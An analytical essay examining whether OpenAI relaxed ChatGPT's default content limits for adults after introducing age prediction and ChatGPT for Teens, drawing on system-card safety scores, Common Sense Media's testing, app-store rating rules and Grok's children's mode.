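The passage is still relevant to compensating loosening, because OpenAI cited its protections for minors as part of the reason the release was acceptable. Even if the safeguards did not cause the model to change, they may have made OpenAI more willing to release a model it would otherwise have retrained, which would count as compensating loosening. The card does not show whether OpenAI would have held the model back without them.

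If OpenAI did rely on the safeguards in this way, it did so forty days before the general rollout of age prediction. Until then, a 15-year-old who had given a false birth date and whom the early rollout had missed was using the general version, protected only by the new filter. Under the simple model, the minors whom OpenAI couldn't yet identify were a reason to keep the default low.

Oddly, the score for sexual content rose slightly in the same card, from 0.917 to 0.927. This may be because the test counts policy violations in a fixed set of hard conversations, and a model can refuse fewer requests overall without committing more violations in that set. But OpenAI referred to "other types" of disallowed sexual content, which implies that the sexualised text itself broke the rules, so the test should have caught some of it. Either way, a stable score is poor evidence that a model hasn't become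 more permissive.

The larger drops in that card were on hate, where GPT-5.2 Instant fell from 0.897 to 0.802, and harassment, where it fell from 0.836 to 0.770. Teenagers leaving would be no reason to relax limits on harassment, so scores evidently move by this much for reasons unrelated to age.

### GPT-5.3 Instant and the spring of 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers the next default model, contains the numbers that look most like compensating loosening. The score for sexual content fell from 0.926 to 0.866, so the failure rate nearly doubled, from 7.4% to 13.4%. The score for graphic violence fell from 0.852 to 0.781 and the score for self-harm from 0.923 to 0.895, while the score for non-violent illicit behaviour rose from 0.832 to 0.921.

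The model had become more permissive on subjects where companies often set different limits for teenagers and adults, and stricter about helping with crime, where age hardly matters. The timing is also consistent with a link to age prediction, since OpenAI tested the version it shipped on 26 February, five weeks after it began the general rollout of that feature.

But when OpenAI retested the same two models in May for its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), only part of the pattern appeared again.

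| Change from GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant | March card | May card |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | −0.060 | −0.083 |
| Self-harm | −0.028 | −0.052 |
| Graphic violence | −0.071 | +0.101 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | +0.089 | −0.020 |

The fall in graphic violence became a rise, and the gain on illicit behaviour became a small loss. OpenAI had warned in March that the drop in graphic violence had low statistical significance. It also updated GPT-5.3 Instant between the two cards, but described that update as a change to the tone of follow-ups, which seems unlikely to explain a reversal of this size. The declines in sexual content and self-harm appear in both cards, so they deserve more weight.

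The fall in the self-harm score was more likely a side effect of the release's general aim than a deliberate choice. OpenAI was facing lawsuits over suicides, some involving adults, and had just spent months training its models to respond better to people in distress. But in response to user complaints, it also wanted GPT-5.3 Instant to produce fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. A model that has learned to hold back less may also hold back less when it should, and that could happen with or without a teen version.

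OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant performed, on average, above GPT-5.1 Instant and below GPT-5.2 Instant. A plain average of the eight content scores instead puts GPT-5.3 (0.905) slightly below GPT-5.1 (0.909). OpenAI's order holds if the average also includes three newer tests, in which a simulated user has a long conversation about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. OpenAI may have calculated its average differently, but the order depends on which tests are included, and an average hides the fall in the sexual content score.

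OpenAI defended the release differently for the two subjects. On self-harm, it said it had monitored the model in online experiments and "did not observe an increase in undesirable responses". It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The online finding is somewhat reassuring, but such measurements have wide error bars, and a small trial could easily miss a modest increase in such rare responses.

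OpenAI gave no online result for sexual content. It said that ChatGPT had filters "intended to mitigate this behavior" and that it was still improving them. The scores are for the model without those filters, so adults may have noticed little difference. The ban had not changed, and in May OpenAI still described the filter as a way to keep "graphic erotic content" from reaching users.

GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in early May, as NDTV reported, and the scores dropped again, from 0.857 to 0.806 on sexual content and from 0.867 to 0.703 on gore. This time OpenAI marked both changes as statistically significant, using an exact McNemar test, which counts only the prompts where one model passed and the other failed. If the models were equally safe, each of those prompts would be as likely to favour one as the other. For example, if the new model did worse on 15 of 20 such prompts, the probability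 of a split at least that uneven by chance would be about 4%, just below the conventional 5% threshold.

Such a test is useful because some of the prompt sets appear to be small. The August scores for extremism include 0.943, 0.925 and 0.906, which match 50, 49 and 48 acceptable answers out of 53. If the set has 53 prompts, one answer changes the score by almost 0.02.

OpenAI responded to the May results much as it had in December, saying that a filter would catch graphic erotica and that users it believed to be under 18 would get extra protection from sexual content and gore. By then age prediction was in general use, so this protection covered many more teenagers than it had in December. It was also the only specific safeguard OpenAI mentioned for gore. That makes gore in GPT-5.5 Instant a better candidate than anything in the GPT-5.3 card for a case where OpenAI loosened the general rules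 because minors had separate protection, although OpenAI still described the result as a test score, not a choice.

### The reversal in May and the August models

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May. Its release notes described the new version as easier to read, more natural in everyday conversation and less reliant on bullet points. In the August card, which lists a May update of the model, the score for sexual content rises from 0.836 to 0.989 and the score for gore from 0.604 to 0.797. Failures on sexual content therefore fell from about one in six to about one in ninety. This was the largest change in the sexual content score between consecutive models since the October 2025 retraining, and it made the model stricter while age prediction was in full operation.

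OpenAI reversed course within a month, which is hard to explain if it had meant to give adults more freedom because teenagers now had their own protections. The company had shelved adult mode in March and may have wanted the model to follow the ban again. The update also suggests that OpenAI did not see filters and teen safeguards as a permanent substitute for training, though it gave no reason for the change in its release note.

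Two other scores in the August card, from OpenAI's separate test on sexual content involving minors, help clarify what kind of change this was. The test concerns what the model depicts, regardless of who is asking, and OpenAI forbids such content for all users.

| Model, as scored in August 2026 | Sexual content | Sexual content involving minors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.888 | 0.872 |
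| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.970 | 0.939 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.914 | 0.922 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.974 | 0.966 |

The two columns fell and recovered together, never more than about 0.03 apart. If OpenAI had carefully relaxed its limits for adults, the first column should have fallen while the second stayed high, because moving teenagers to another version gives no reason to relax the ban on sexual content about children. It looks as if the model became less strict about sexual requests in general, and OpenAI then corrected it.

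Deliberate loosening could produce the same pattern if it affected more than the content it was meant to allow. OpenAI's engineers reportedly had a similar problem with adult mode, when models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest. Some of that work might have been used in the default models. The dates are consistent with this, but there is no direct evidence for it.

In August OpenAI gave users on paid plans GPT-5.6 Sol and users on free and low-cost plans GPT-5.6 Luna. Sol scored significantly lower than the June model on sexual content and gore, while Luna scored about the same on sexual content and higher on gore. OpenAI applied age prediction to both groups. If it had loosened its defaults because teenagers had left, it would presumably have loosened both models, unless it thought that few of the teenagers its software missed were on paid plans. A simpler explanation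 for the different scores is that the two models differ in size and training.

The effect on adults can only be estimated roughly, because the August card omits GPT-5.2 Instant, the last default before the age prediction rollout. On sexual content, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.060 above GPT-5.3 Instant in March and 0.083 above it in May. Adding those gaps to GPT-5.3's August score of 0.888 gives an estimate of about 0.95 to 0.97. By this estimate, Luna, at 0.974, was about as strict as GPT-5.2 Instant or slightly stricter, and Sol, at 0.914, was looser. The estimate combines results from separate tests, so it can't support a finer comparison.

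Results on hard prompts may also differ from what ordinary users get. OpenAI's card for the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol included estimates based on more typical traffic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, read them as similar to or slightly better than those for GPT-5.5, except that Sol produced more sexual and gory output. He thought this was "probably better" because he doesn't object to gore that a user wants. Readers who agree would count part of the fall in these scores as an improvement, at least when the user is an adult.

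### Breaking a policy and relaxing it

The not_unsafe score measures how well a model follows OpenAI's policy at the time. A falling score means the model is breaking that policy more often, not that OpenAI has decided to allow more. If anything, loosening the policy would raise the score.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 14 of them break the policy, for a score of 0.86. OpenAI then decides to allow adults the kind of content found in ten of those 14. The model gives the same 100 answers, but only four now break the policy, so the score rises to 0.96. Someone comparing the two system cards would conclude that the model had become safer.

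After OpenAI wrote stricter guidance on delusions and emotional reliance in October 2025, answers that might have passed before could count as failures. The test for emotional reliance was also unsettled at first. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 on it in one system card and 0.688 in another published sixteen days later.

The falls in the sexual-content score from March to May 2026 therefore can't be the direct result of a more permissive policy. They came from changes in the model, the prompts or the grader. The model is the most likely source, since the decline from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 appears in two separate cards. Evidence of a policy change would have to come from the wording of the rules or from a comparison that grades old and new models against the same standard. The rules on erotica show no sign of such a change after February 2025.

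## ChatGPT for Teens and how well it protects

Moving teenagers to a stricter version allows looser rules for adults only if teenagers end up using that version and it protects them. The simple model represented the first condition with *e*, the share of minors who get past the age gate, but it assumed that the teen version did no harm.

If a flaw in ChatGPT for Teens comes from the general version, the best default for adults becomes stricter. If the flaw would exist whatever the rules for adults, OpenAI should fix it in the teen version, and the best default for adults doesn't change. The nonprofit Common Sense Media, which tested ChatGPT for Teens in 2026, points out that the product is a collection of settings, prompts and filters that OpenAI turns on for teenage accounts, rather than a separate model. Some of what OpenAI lets the underlying model do for adults may therefore reach teenagers.

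Let *k* be the fraction of the general version's permissiveness that gets through. Teenagers in the teen version then face a permissiveness of k·s, and the best default for adults becomes

s = (1−m)b / ((1−m)a + m·h·(e + (1−e)k²))

With the same illustrative values as before and a gate that misses 12% of minors, the best default is 0.44 if the teen version lets nothing through (k = 0), which matches the earlier answer. It falls to 0.36 if half gets through, and to 0.24 if everything does, the same as with no teen version.

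### Principles, age prediction and the August launch

OpenAI published its rules for teenage users before it could reliably identify them. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (18 December 2025) introduced the Under-18 Principles, which are based on four commitments. The model should put teenagers' safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals, and encourage them to seek support offline. It should also treat them "like teens", without talking down to them or treating them as adults, and be clear about what they can expect.

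The principles for teenagers call for extra care with self-harm, romantic or sexual role play, explicit content, dangerous activities, drugs, body image and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The rest of the Model Spec still applies to teenagers, so these principles add to the general rules without replacing any of them.

At that point OpenAI was applying its teen protections mainly to people who said they were under 18 when they signed up. Age prediction is meant to identify the other minors, based on how long an account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, the general topics of conversation and the age the user gave.

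OpenAI has changed how it describes what happens when it is unsure of a user's age. In *Building towards age prediction* (September 2025), it promised to "default to the under-18 experience" when it was not confident of someone's age. Its January 2026 announcement mentioned only "a safer experience". Fried (2026) then reported in *Not safe for kids* OpenAI's explanation that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users meanwhile get some added content protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. So a new account whose owner claims to be an adult seems to start with protections somewhere between those of the general version and ChatGPT for Teens.

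Adults whom the software moves to the teen version can appeal by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside identity service, which deletes it within seven days. Once they have verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it. In January the company said wrongly classified users would always have a quick way to confirm their age. But OpenAI now says on its age prediction help page that verification is not available to every account, although any adult moved to the teen version by an updated prediction can still use it.

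The August launch combined these features under one name and added others, including Study Hours, during which new chats begin in a tutoring mode, and a warning before teenagers upload sensitive images. OpenAI also announced that parents with linked accounts would get alerts about eating disorders, as they already did about suicide and self-harm. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Axios that without a safe space of their own, teenagers would go to "a less safe model experience" (*OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens*).

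### Which limits apply only to teenagers

Adults already have some protection in most of the areas where OpenAI restricts teenagers. The table draws on OpenAI's Model Spec, help pages and launch announcement, and on the side-by-side comparison in its *Strong Teen Safety Protections*.

| Subject | Already applies to adults | Applies only to teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | The model should recognise distress and steer people towards help | Fewer depictions of self-harm, even in fiction; alerts to a linked parent |
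| Sexual content | No erotica, with exceptions for creative and similar contexts | No sexual or romantic role play, even if it is not explicit |
| Violence | No extreme gore, with the same exceptions | Less graphic violence; no first-person violent role play, even if it is not graphic |
| Attachment | No language that isolates people or makes them emotionally reliant | No romantic language, no suggestion of feelings or consciousness, no calling itself a friend unprompted |
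| Dieting and dares | General rules against contributing to harm | Less content that promotes extreme dieting, beauty standards or risky viral challenges |
| Long sessions | Reminders to take a break | More frequent reminders, which also point out that ChatGPT is an AI |
| Advertising | Possible on the free and Go plans | None at present |

The teen and adult rules differ most on role play and on how the chatbot talks about itself. They differ little on self-harm, because most of what OpenAI forbids there is dangerous at any age. A limit that applies only to teenagers doesn't show that OpenAI loosened the adult rules, since it may have only made the teen rules stricter.

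### Age errors in both directions

The claim that OpenAI's system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report on adult mode. Engadget gives this as the rate "at one point", and The Decoder as the rate "at times". When OpenAI shelved adult mode later that month, The Decoder repeated the number without a qualifier, and it has since looked like the system's fixed error rate.

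None of these articles gives the date of the measurement, the number and ages of the users, or how OpenAI knew their real ages. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards, without giving these details. The figure predates the launch of ChatGPT for Teens by at least five months, and OpenAI says it keeps refining the software.

The missing details could move the result either way. If the 12% covers only minors who gave a false age, the share of all minors who end up in the general version is lower, because OpenAI doesn't need to predict the age of those who tell the truth. If half of minors tell the truth, *e* falls to 6%, and the best adult default in the simple model rises from 0.44 to 0.47. The ages of the minors the system misses also matter. Many are probably 17-year-olds, who are hard to tell from 18-year-olds and for whom the mistake matters less. Missing 12% of 13-year-olds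 would be much more worrying.

Common Sense Media's testers tried to trigger age prediction on several accounts they had registered with an age of 19. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats. They talked about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version.

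OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately requires several signals rather than relying only on what a user says. The test shows that a child can state their age plainly and still spend a week outside the teen version. It doesn't show that the system would never have caught these accounts, since a prediction may take two weeks, and it covered too few accounts to give an error rate. OpenAI could move such accounts to the teen version at once and let the occasional adult who had been joking or writing dialogue prove their age. That would inconvenience those adults, but it would prevent a greater harm.

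Tech Policy Press notes that ChatGPT lacks the app-store gates and credit-card checks that other services can fall back on, which makes age prediction its "first line of defense", and asks how accurate that prediction needs to be. The answer depends on which rules are loosened for adults. A system accurate enough to justify more swearing may still let through far too many minors to justify freer discussion of drug doses.

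ChatGPT can also put adults in the teen version by mistake. TechRadar suggested that a new account, late-night use or an interest in subjects popular with teenagers might be enough to cause this. Some users objected to sending a selfie to verify their age, and one threatened to cancel their subscription if asked. For a misplaced adult who won't verify, the teen version makes ChatGPT's rules stricter rather than looser.

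Even a low error rate could put many adults in the teen version, because adults far outnumber teenagers. Suppose that one user in ten is a minor, and that the gate correctly identifies 88% of minors but wrongly flags 5% of adults (an invented figure). Of every 100 users, about nine minors and four or five adults would end up in the teen version, so about a third of its users would be adults. OpenAI shows no advertisements in the teen version, so it has a commercial reason, besides the complaints, not to flag too many people.

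### Common Sense Media's tests

Common Sense Media favours separate versions for minors in principle. In August, before testing OpenAI's version, its Youth AI Safety Institute called them "the right direction". After the tests, the institute gave the product its worst rating. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October 2026, called ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it.

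The testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. They repeated many prompts on similar accounts. For the mental-health tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 prompts called for a crisis resource. The testers then checked what ChatGPT offered an account registered to a 13-year-old.

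| Replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent wording, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

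The fourth row is the source of the institute's headline finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals. But it had missed nearly one in four before the launch. The difference is about six replies and could easily be chance, so most of this problem existed before ChatGPT for Teens.

The measure is also strict, because a reply whose only advice to a teenager is to talk to a parent counts as a miss. That strictness is justified because one of the institute's invented teenagers, a suicidal 14-year-old, lived with an abusive father.

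The ten-point fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, and the change varied widely by topic. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. OpenAI told Fried that its own larger data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the period. Both findings could be true, because the institute used a fixed set of prompts while OpenAI's figures depend on what real teenagers were asking about. More conversations about crises would produce more hotline messages even if each conversation was less likely to include one.

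It is also unclear whether the teen settings caused any of these changes. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models in August, and the institute acknowledged that its design can't separate the effects of a new model from those of new settings. Replies became about half as long. Nearly all replies to the crisis prompts contained a question before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards. These questions were often safety checks, such as whether the user felt faint. Such a broad change in style seems more likely to come from a new model than from a teen setting. If so, a choice OpenAI made for its general audience changed how ChatGPT responds to teenagers in crisis, which is the kind of carry-over that *k* represents.

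The results for parental alerts are worse but more disputed. The institute created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's, and had testers explicitly discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that links need about three hours to take effect and that much of the testing happened too early. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, answered that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still triggered no alerts.

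The longer mental-health tests did produce alerts, but rarely. On one account before the launch, 541 prompts that warranted a crisis resource led to two alerts, one of them three days late. On another account after the launch, 251 such prompts led to two alerts, both within an hour. The institute infers that alerts depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. That may be right, but the older accounts had also been linked for weeks, so the linking delay could explain part of the pattern. Either way, parents who have just linked an account can't rely on alerts that evening, and those who never link one get no alerts.

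ChatGPT refused all the explicit sexual and romantic role play the testers tried, before and after the launch, and generally gave no instructions for self-harm or restrictive eating. It was less consistent about violence. When asked to act out a scene with a woman who threatens to shoot herself, it declined but began narrating the scene in the next sentence, despite the new rule against first-person violent role play.

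The rules on friendship had little visible effect. The institute ran 168 prompts about everyday life and relationships on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most replies matched those from before the launch. ChatGPT still named a favourite colour. When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much they talked to it, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It refused a kiss but answered "Are you cheating on me?" as a partner would.

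*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media as saying that the product "isn't actually acting that differently" from the previous version. That comparison is with what teenagers had before, since the institute's earlier accounts also belonged to supposed teenagers and already had OpenAI's older teen protections. The tests therefore show how little the August launch changed, but they don't show how far the teen version differs from the general one, which we need to know to decide how much freedom a separate version can justify.

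*ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a small direct comparison in which a Business Insider reporter requested an 800-word essay on *The Crucible* from an adult account and from an account for a fictional 15-year-old. The teen version refused at first, then after slight resistance wrote a "model essay" of 608 words, and later one of 776 words that was about as detailed as the adult version's. OpenAI said it was still rolling the product out that day. In the institute's later tests with Study Mode off, ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments, compared with about 80% before the launch.

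Doing someone's homework is much less serious than encouraging self-harm, and these results give no reason to restrict adults. They do suggest that some teen rules are light instructions added to a model that still tends to behave as it does for adults. The tests suggest a low *k* for sexual role play and a higher one for violent role play and friend-like talk. The teen version therefore gives OpenAI its best argument for adult freedom on sexual content, provided that the age gate works.

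### Tests that use a younger person's standard

With the August launch, OpenAI said it had added under-18 evaluations to its system cards. The evaluations measure how well its models meet teen-specific standards in difficult cases involving self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content and age-restricted goods. Common Sense Media credited OpenAI for this but complained that the company had published no safety data on individual features.

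The complaint matters because a model can score perfectly on such an evaluation while OpenAI applies adult rules to the teenager who most needs protection. The evaluations test the model's answers but not age prediction or parental alerts. It would help if OpenAI also ran the same prompts through the adult version and graded both sets of answers by the same standard. The difference would show how much protection the teen version adds.

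Research on younger children gives some idea of what a minor loses when a chatbot doesn't know their age. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, May 2026) introduced KIDBench, a set of 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. Thirteen models received the questions in three versions, one with no sign that a child was asking, one with wording that hinted at it, and one with an instruction telling the model that it was answering a child of that age. Another language model then graded the replies from 1 to 5 on criteria such as safe content, suitable language and sensible boundaries.

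Every model did worst when there was no sign of a child, with average scores between 2.74 and 3.31. Hints of a child raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and the explicit instruction added another 0.78. When the age was stated, every model scored above 3.8, and GPT-5-Mini, the only OpenAI model in the test, reached 4.87.

The grader applied a child's standard throughout, and found replies pitched at the wrong developmental level in 88% of the cases without hints. An accurate medical explanation of puberty could fail for that reason and still be what an adult wanted, so the low scores don't mean that the models gave dangerous answers to adults. The children in the benchmark are also too young to be allowed on ChatGPT, whose minimum age is 13.

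Still, the benchmark is relevant to minors whom an age gate misses. Hints about a user's age in a conversation can improve a reply even when the account has the wrong age, which may reduce the effect of a misclassification. Common Sense Media observed this only partly. ChatGPT recognised that a user was 13, but Common Sense Media found no additional safeguards. It also could not detect any difference between the replies to accounts for 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, so even teenagers who give their true age may get answers suited to someone older.

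### Elgan's case for a safer adult version

Elgan argues from the teen version that adults should have the safer product too. He says OpenAI knew its chatbot could foster harmful attachment. OpenAI warned in its documentation for GPT-4o that remembering personal details created "the potential for over-reliance and dependence", and it found in a joint study with MIT that people who used chatbots more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on them. In October 2025 it published a definition of unhealthy attachment and an estimate of how common it was. Elgan argues that the teen version proves OpenAI also had a remedy, which it "shipped to teenagers only". He attributes this to money, because attached users keep subscribing, see more advertisements and are less likely to switch to a rival, and OpenAI must eventually repay investors who have put in some $190 billion.

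OpenAI's retraining in October 2025 was meant to reduce emotional reliance among all users, and the rule against language that isolates people also covers adults, so the claim that these protections are only for teenagers is wrong in an important respect. The study is also weaker evidence than Elgan suggests, because lonely people may turn to chatbots more often.

The institute's later tests cast doubt on his claim that OpenAI can turn these features off at will. OpenAI wrote a rule that ChatGPT should not suggest to teenagers that it has feelings, but the model still told them how glad it was that they enjoyed their chats. OpenAI had evidently not yet got the model to follow the rule. That is hardly a defence of the company's product, but it undermines the idea that OpenAI has a finished, safer version ready to release.

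OpenAI's main reason for treating teenagers and adults differently is adolescent development. When it announced age prediction, it cited known differences in how teenagers perceive risk, control impulses, respond to peers and regulate emotions. Elgan calls this a "fig leaf", though he accepts that the harm to teenagers is real. The differences justify stricter rules for a 14-year-old than for a 40-year-old, but they don't show that the rules for adults are strict enough. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who was not involved in the tests, told NPR that a humanlike style of interaction was "not OK for kids, probably not for adults as well".

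The other reply appeals to adult autonomy. Fortune reported in October 2025 that Altman wants to give people a lot of freedom to use AI as they choose, and to help them reach their long-term goals "without being paternalistic". Elgan says less attachment would not reduce ChatGPT's value as a source of information. That is probably true, but many adults also use it for fiction, role-play or company, and the teen rules would take some of that away.

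Autonomy is a good reason to let adults ask for a flirtatious character, but a much weaker reason for a chatbot to express affection to people who never asked for it. OpenAI could apply the teen rules on feelings and friendship to adults by default and let them choose something warmer. This would address much of Elgan's complaint while still leaving adults the choice.

Elgan concedes that the teen version is "only marginally stricter" on suicide and self-harm. This weakens his charge where the stakes are highest, because OpenAI has not reserved much safer rules on those topics for teenagers alone. It also weakens the case for using the teen version to justify looser self-harm rules for adults, since the danger is similar at any age.

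## App-store age ratings, Grok, Character.AI and Meta

Apple and Google also help decide which chatbots a teenager can use. Every app in their stores carries an age rating, and parents can block downloads by rating. A company with a permissive chatbot might add a children's mode and hope to keep a low rating for the whole app. If the stores allow that, the children's mode brings minors into the product, an effect that the simple model left out.

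Suppose two in every 100 users of an 18+ chatbot are minors. The company adds a children's mode, the app's rating falls to 13+, and minors rise to ten in every 100 users. If half of them give a false age, five in every 100 users are now minors using the general version, up from two. These figures are invented, but they show how a children's mode can protect some minors and still expose more minors to adult material than before.

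### How an app gets its rating

Developers largely rate their own apps on Apple's store. Apple's *Set an app age rating* explains that the developer fills in a questionnaire about the app's features and how often each kind of sensitive content appears, and Apple converts the answers into a rating. The developer can choose a rating higher than the calculated one, and must do so if the app's own terms set a higher minimum age.

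Until July 2025, Apple's age bands were 4+, 9+, 12+ and 17+. Apple then replaced the top two with 13+, 16+ and 18+. According to MacRumors (2025), Apple moved existing apps to the new bands using the answers their developers had already given. The table below lists some of the triggers from Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions*.

| Rating | Sexual or romantic content | Some other triggers |
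|---|---|---|
| 4+ | None | Messaging, user-generated content |
| 9+ | Infrequent suggestive themes | Infrequent cartoon violence, loot boxes |
| 13+ | Infrequent sexual content that is not explicit | Social media, infrequent realistic violence |
| 16+ | Frequent suggestive themes | Unrestricted web access |
| 18+ | Frequent sexual content that is not explicit; dating; romantic or sexual virtual companions | Gambling, frequent realistic violence |
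| Barred from the store | Graphic sexual content | Prolonged graphic or sadistic violence |

Apple counts "erotic or sensual dialog" as non-explicit sexual content. So before Apple added a separate rule for companions in November 2026, a chatbot that talked this way could be rated 13+ or 18+, depending on whether its developer ticked "infrequent" or "frequent".

That distinction suits a game with a fixed script, where a reviewer can count the scenes. With a chatbot, the frequency depends on the user. Erotic replies may be a tiny share of the app's total output but make up most of the conversation for a user who wants them. When Apple revised the bands, it told developers that "AI assistants and chatbot functionality" affect how often sensitive content appears, according to PPC Land, so developers have to count what the chatbot writes. The quoted instruction doesn't specify whether they should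 count across all users or for the users who see the most.

Google also starts with a questionnaire, but it passes the developer's answers to several outside rating authorities, which set the ratings and work together in the International Age Rating Coalition. In the United States, apps get the labels used by the video-game industry's ratings board: Everyone, Everyone 10+, Teen, Mature 17+ and Adults Only 18+. The process is largely automatic. When Google introduced it, the coalition planned to check only the most popular apps manually, according to BetaNews' *Google revamps age rating system for Android apps in Play Store*.

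Both companies can punish a false answer. Google may suspend or remove the app. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* tell developers to answer "honestly" and warn that a wrong rating could prompt an inquiry from regulators. Apple also has staff review every app before it goes on sale, so it doesn't rely on the questionnaire alone.

People disagree about how well these reviews catch bad ratings. In a letter to Apple in July, US Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had found about 200 apps with inappropriate content and children's ratings within 24 hours in late 2024. He also raised a report that YouTube's rating had fallen from 17+ to 12+ without a clear explanation, which would have unlocked the app for children whose parents had blocked everything rated 17+. Ossoff asked how many people at Apple work on the accuracy of ratings and what the company does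 when an app's rating conflicts with its terms. Two hundred apps are a tiny part of the store, but the true number is probably much higher because the researchers found these in one day.

### When a children's mode affects the rating

Apple's tables have no general rule that lowers an app's age rating for having a children's mode. Developers report in the questionnaire whether an app has parental controls or checks users' ages, and Apple's *Design safe and age‑appropriate experiences for your apps and games* explains that parents can see the answers on the app's store page. But the tables list both features as allowed in a 4+ app, and neither lowers a rating that another answer requires. If sexual content is frequent in the general mode, the app is rated 18+, however strict the children's mode is.

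A few narrower rules do allow a lower rating for an app with an age gate or an off switch, most clearly the rule on social media. Since September 2026, developers submitting an app or an update have had to declare whether it has a social feed, and a feed normally means a rating of at least 13+. But if the developer turns the feed off for children under 13, the app "may" receive a lower rating, according to Apple's June notice, as quoted in *The App Store's Social Media Checkbox and What It Costs* (Crosley, 2026). The developer must use Apple's age-range tool to identify those children and show them only suitable user-made content.

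This is a small-scale example of the arrangement in question, because a restricted variant lowers the whole app's rating while everyone else keeps the unrestricted feed. Crosley, a software developer, found that Apple's reference table contradicted the notice by listing apps with and without the restriction at 13+. Apple's current global table lists only the unrestricted feed at 13+, which removes the contradiction. In Brazil, South Korea and Vietnam, both kinds of app still get the same rating, so the restriction does not lower it.

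Another exception covers "creator" apps, where users publish videos, articles or small games. Apple allows these apps to carry material above their age rating if they label it and use a "verified or declared age" to keep younger users out. A declared age is the age the user gives. The exception wouldn't cover a companion that the chatbot company designed itself. It might cover characters made by users, as on Character.AI, although Apple's definition does not mention chatbots.

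As of April 2026, Apple's guidelines also let an app show "incidental" adult material from a web service if the material is hidden by default and the user turns it on through the website. This is a content switch, but it applies only to user-generated content, and "incidental" excludes apps whose main attraction is adult material. Apple bans pornography from its store, even behind a switch.

In November 2026 Apple removed most of the remaining ways for a companion chatbot to get an age rating below 18+. Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, a page of notices to developers, includes a new questionnaire item called "Dating and Relationships". It covers dating apps and any "virtual companion that engages a user in sexual or romantic content", and it carries a minimum rating of 18+. Developers have had to answer it with each update since 16 November, and every app must have an answer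 on file by 12 January 2027.

Unlike the social media rule, the published text of this rule has no exception for an app that switches the companion off for minors. A company whose app has both a romantic companion and a children's mode apparently has to accept an 18+ rating for the whole app, remove the companion, or move it to a separate app. An 18+ rating would keep the app from children whose parents block downloads by rating, even if those children would have used only the children's mode.

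OpenAI would face the same choice if it revived adult mode as a persistent romantic character inside the ChatGPT app. An occasional love scene in a story would probably not fall under Apple's definition, which describes a persistent character or companion.

### Grok's ratings and its children's mode

An app can contain material far outside its age rating. In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI added animated companions to Grok, including the flirtatious Ani, while Apple's App Store rated the app 12+. 9to5Mac reported that the journalist Casey Newton had found Ani "more than willing to describe virtual sex with the user", including bondage.

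Apple's age ratings at the time allowed a 12+ app to contain sexual content only if it was infrequent or mild, and required a 17+ rating if it was frequent or intense. Newton's account suggests that even 17+ may have been too low, because Apple bans explicit descriptions of sex meant to arouse. The following month, xAI added an image and video tool with a "spicy" setting for sexualised output.

Grok already had a children's mode when the character Ani was introduced. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI company is releasing a new version of its chatbot* reported that some users found Ani still active in that mode, although it filtered another character, a foul-mouthed red panda called Bad Rudi, more strictly. A bug in a new feature could explain these user reports.

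Common Sense Media examined the app more carefully between November 2025 and 22 January 2026, using accounts for supposed 13- to 17-year-olds. By then Apple's store had it at 13+ and Google's at Teen. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), users who truthfully gave an age under 18 in the app got a much narrower product:

- The ordinary chat mode was available, but the "sexy", "romantic" and "conspiracy" modes were not.
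- Voice chat was limited to a story time and a trivia game.
- The only companion was Good Rudi, a milder version of the red panda.
- Paying users could still generate images.

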